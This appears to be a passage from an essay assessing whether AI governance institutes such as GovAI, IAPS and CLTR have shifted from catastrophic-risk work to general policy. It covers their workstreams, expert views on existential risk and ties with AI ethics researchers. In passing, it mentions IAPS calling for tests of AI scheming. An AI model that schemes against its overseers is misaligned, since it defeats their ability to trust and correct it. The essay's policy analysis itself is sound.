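GovAI's reports describe seven research workstreams for 2024 and six for 2025. The table sorts them by the examples GovAI gives. I classed a workstream as "catastrophic risk" if most of its examples concern severe dangers from the most capable models, as "general policy" if they would interest an official who was not worried about those dangers, and otherwise as "mixed".

| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
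|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 2: risk management; frontier AI regulation | 3: risk management; threat modelling; regulatory design for frontier AI |
| Mixed | 4: compute governance; agent governance; technical governance; international governance | 1: agent governance |
| General policy | 1: economics of AI | 2: US policy; economics of AI |

Both ends of the range grew and the middle shrank, partly because of relabelling. GovAI dropped its compute governance workstream in 2025 but kept forecasting how many models would pass training-compute thresholds (now under regulatory design) and writing about chip exports (now under US policy). The counts also treat all workstreams as equal, though GovAI doesn't publish how many people work on each.

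It is unclear how to classify the regulatory work, which includes a broad history of British AI policy and a study of companies that modify other developers' models. If frontier regulation is counted as "mixed" in both years, the counts become one, five and one for 2024 and two, two and two for 2025, so the first and last categories still grow.

The study of data centres in the United Arab Emirates is hard to classify for another reason. It compares the costs of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in the two countries, and its findings concern energy, construction and permits, so it belongs under general policy, however its author hoped it would be used. A specialist in compute governance would still care about the topic, because where companies build data centres decides which governments can inspect them or cut off their chips.

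Research on labour is also general policy work. In 2025 GovAI reported that language models could directly affect an average of 17 per cent of the tasks in American companies, or 47 per cent if companies partly built the models into their software. A randomised trial found that AI tools raised lawyers' productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks tested. Neither result has much to do with catastrophic risk, but Dafoe's 2018 agenda included unemployment and inequality, so a longtermist founder had thought such work worth doing.

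Meanwhile GovAI's work on severe dangers became more concrete. GovAI helped survey biologists and forecasters about how language models might change the risk of an epidemic, and found that the models had already passed ability levels the experts had not expected until after 2030. For 2026 its researchers planned to publish studies of how attackers could use AI to attack the electrical grid, carry out chemical attacks and write new computer worms. By the end of 2025 only risk management and threat modelling had formal research teams, and both subjects fall under catastrophic risk.

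The research GovAI chose to highlight moved in the opposite direction, towards general policy. Of the six papers featured in its report on 2024, two concern catastrophic risk, four are mixed and none is general policy. Of the five featured a year later, one concerns catastrophic risk (bioterrorism), one is mixed and three are general policy, covering public opinion, companies' exposure to language models and data centres. The numbers are small, but the highlights alone would give the impression that GovAI had moved further from AI safety than its workstreams suggest.

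### What the researchers believe

Surveys of AI experts can't establish what the staff of these institutes believe, because experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of experts on the reasons for their disagreement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for human extinction within a century, with answers across almost the whole range. An institute that hired AI experts without asking about AI risk would employ people with very different views on it.

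A single probability is also a poor summary of a person's position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, an existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power to machines. It also describes a more useful survey question about when humanity should build AGI, with the choices "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" and "as fast as possible". Two people who put the risk at 10 per cent could give different answers if one thinks delay would make AI safer and the other thinks it would let somebody more reckless take the lead. For governance researchers, who advise on this choice, the answer would matter more than the probability.

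Public positions on a pause are easier to find. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the view of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later agree to halt work on the most advanced systems.
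- The United States runs a national project and races for control of AI.
- Governments continue with light regulation.
- States hold one another back through threats of sabotage.

Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and the halt. GovAI's last two annual reports, IAPS's submission to the White House and CLTR's About page contain nothing comparable. GovAI's researchers have proposed a flexible regulator, and IAPS asked for a government that could respond quickly when capabilities change. A government could use some of the same tools for a halt, such as better chip tracking and model tests, but IAPS doesn't suggest one.

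An organisation's silence about pausing AI development is weak evidence that its views have softened. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised *Future Proof* in 2021 for not considering a moratorium on advanced AI, so CLTR and its allies were already avoiding the idea when they were most open about their links to longtermism. GovAI leaves policy recommendations to individual researchers, so it could not easily endorse a ban even if most of its staff wanted one.

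### Ties with the ethics camp

If these institutes were leaving the AI safety camp, they might be expected to work more with researchers in AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give a bleak picture of relations between the two fields. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement". The other 163 papers divide as follows:

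| Attitude to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Coexistence: acknowledges it, but works separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging: looks for common problems without hiding disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit it | 32 |

Ethics papers were more prone to confrontation, and safety papers to coexistence and bridging. But the label "disengagement" is too harsh. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scale gives the lowest mark to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on biased image recognition may have had no reason to discuss superintelligence. The same study found that the two fields share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so researchers can evidently work on the same problem without citing each other.

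The few links between AI safety and AI ethics also depend on a small group of people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics authors. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, less than a tenth of the total, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. The fields could lose much of their contact if some of these people changed jobs or subjects.

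Neither study separates out governance researchers, who could easily be misclassified. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take their ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Researchers at GovAI, which grew out of FHI, published at FAccT in 2024, so their work there would apparently count as AI ethics.

There are better signs of contact. GovAI's 2024 publications include a guide to designing an AI ethics board and a paper on how people outside the richest countries could take part in AI development and governance. GovAI says on its About page that it supports research on inequality, privacy and unaccountable companies because it thinks the solutions to many AI risks are "intertwined". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GovAI and CLTR as civil society reviewers beside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which are better known for work on present harms. Reviewing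 the same document is modest cooperation, though, and fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's idea of coexistence better than their idea of bridging.

### New views, new wording or new people

Researchers may describe themselves differently because their views have changed. They may instead have kept their views and changed their wording for new readers. Or the field may have grown so quickly that many members never held the founders' views.

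The organisations' research counts against a change of views. If the same people had become less worried about advanced AI, they would sound less worried wherever they spoke and would drift away from the subject. Instead, GovAI set up its two teams on severe risks in 2025, during its supposed retreat, and IAPS called for tests of scheming while praising American leadership in AI. Three of GovAI's five directors have advised or overseen it since 2021. The best evidence for a change of views is in their tone. In his introduction to the report on 2025, Ben Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely" before he asks how they can protect the public. But longtermists were never simply opposed to progress, and Bostrom himself wanted to speed up superintelligence in 2002.

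If the organisations had changed only their wording, their language would vary more with the reader than with the date, and their research would have stayed much the same. IAPS fits this well, since the summary it wrote for the White House differs so much in language from the technical requests further down that the two could have come from different institutes. GovAI fits fairly well, since it mentioned FHI in a report for donors and colleagues but not in advertisements aimed at Washington. CLTR, whose main readers are British officials, has had less need to adapt.

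This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any evidence. An institute that uses the language of AI safety counts as frank and one that doesn't counts as tactful, so someone who reasons this way will never find evidence that a researcher has sincerely changed her mind. Tact also doesn't explain why GovAI would spend months studying the productivity of lawyers, unless such studies are meant to get people to listen to other work, and there is no sign of that in GovAI's reports.

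If newcomers account for the change, new subjects would arrive with new staff, while existing staff kept their interests. GovAI doubled in size between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, so newcomers could have had this effect. GovAI asks applicants to its Washington fellowship for "a serious interest" in helping with the transition to advanced AI. It doesn't ask whether they fear a catastrophe, and it welcomes economists, engineers and specialists on China.

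GovAI's general policy work also comes from very few people. Its report on 2025 lists five examples of research under US policy and the economics of AI. Sam Manning wrote or co-wrote four of them, and the fifth, on data centres, is by Amelia Michael, who became a research scholar that year. So most of the apparent shift reflects the interests of two researchers, and it could have happened without anyone else at GovAI changing their views. This is better evidence about the mix of staff than about newcomers' beliefs. Manning was already publishing with GovAI in 2024 and co-wrote its forecast of how many models will pass the compute thresholds, so his choice of topics doesn't show what he thinks about catastrophic risk.

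On balance, changed wording best explains the mission statements, and a broader staff best explains GovAI's topics. Changed views have the least support, but they are also the hardest to observe, because almost all the evidence is documents the organisations published under their own names.

Even good surveys might not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 16 of an institute's 20 employees are longtermists, and it then hires 20 more people, of whom four are. The share of longtermists falls from 80 to 50 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. An institute with a constant staff of 40 would show the same fall if 12 of its 32 longtermists gave up the view, or if those 12 kept it but learned not to admit it.

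The three processes can also cause one another. An institute that describes its work in terms of national competitiveness will attract applicants who care about that, and after a few rounds of hiring the new wording may accurately describe its staff. A researcher who adopts an official's vocabulary to get a meeting may, after five years of meetings, come to share some of the official's priorities. Telling these cases apart would require questioning the same people repeatedly and in confidence. GovAI is well placed to do this because it already surveys its alumni, but its reports don't include alumni's opinions about AI.
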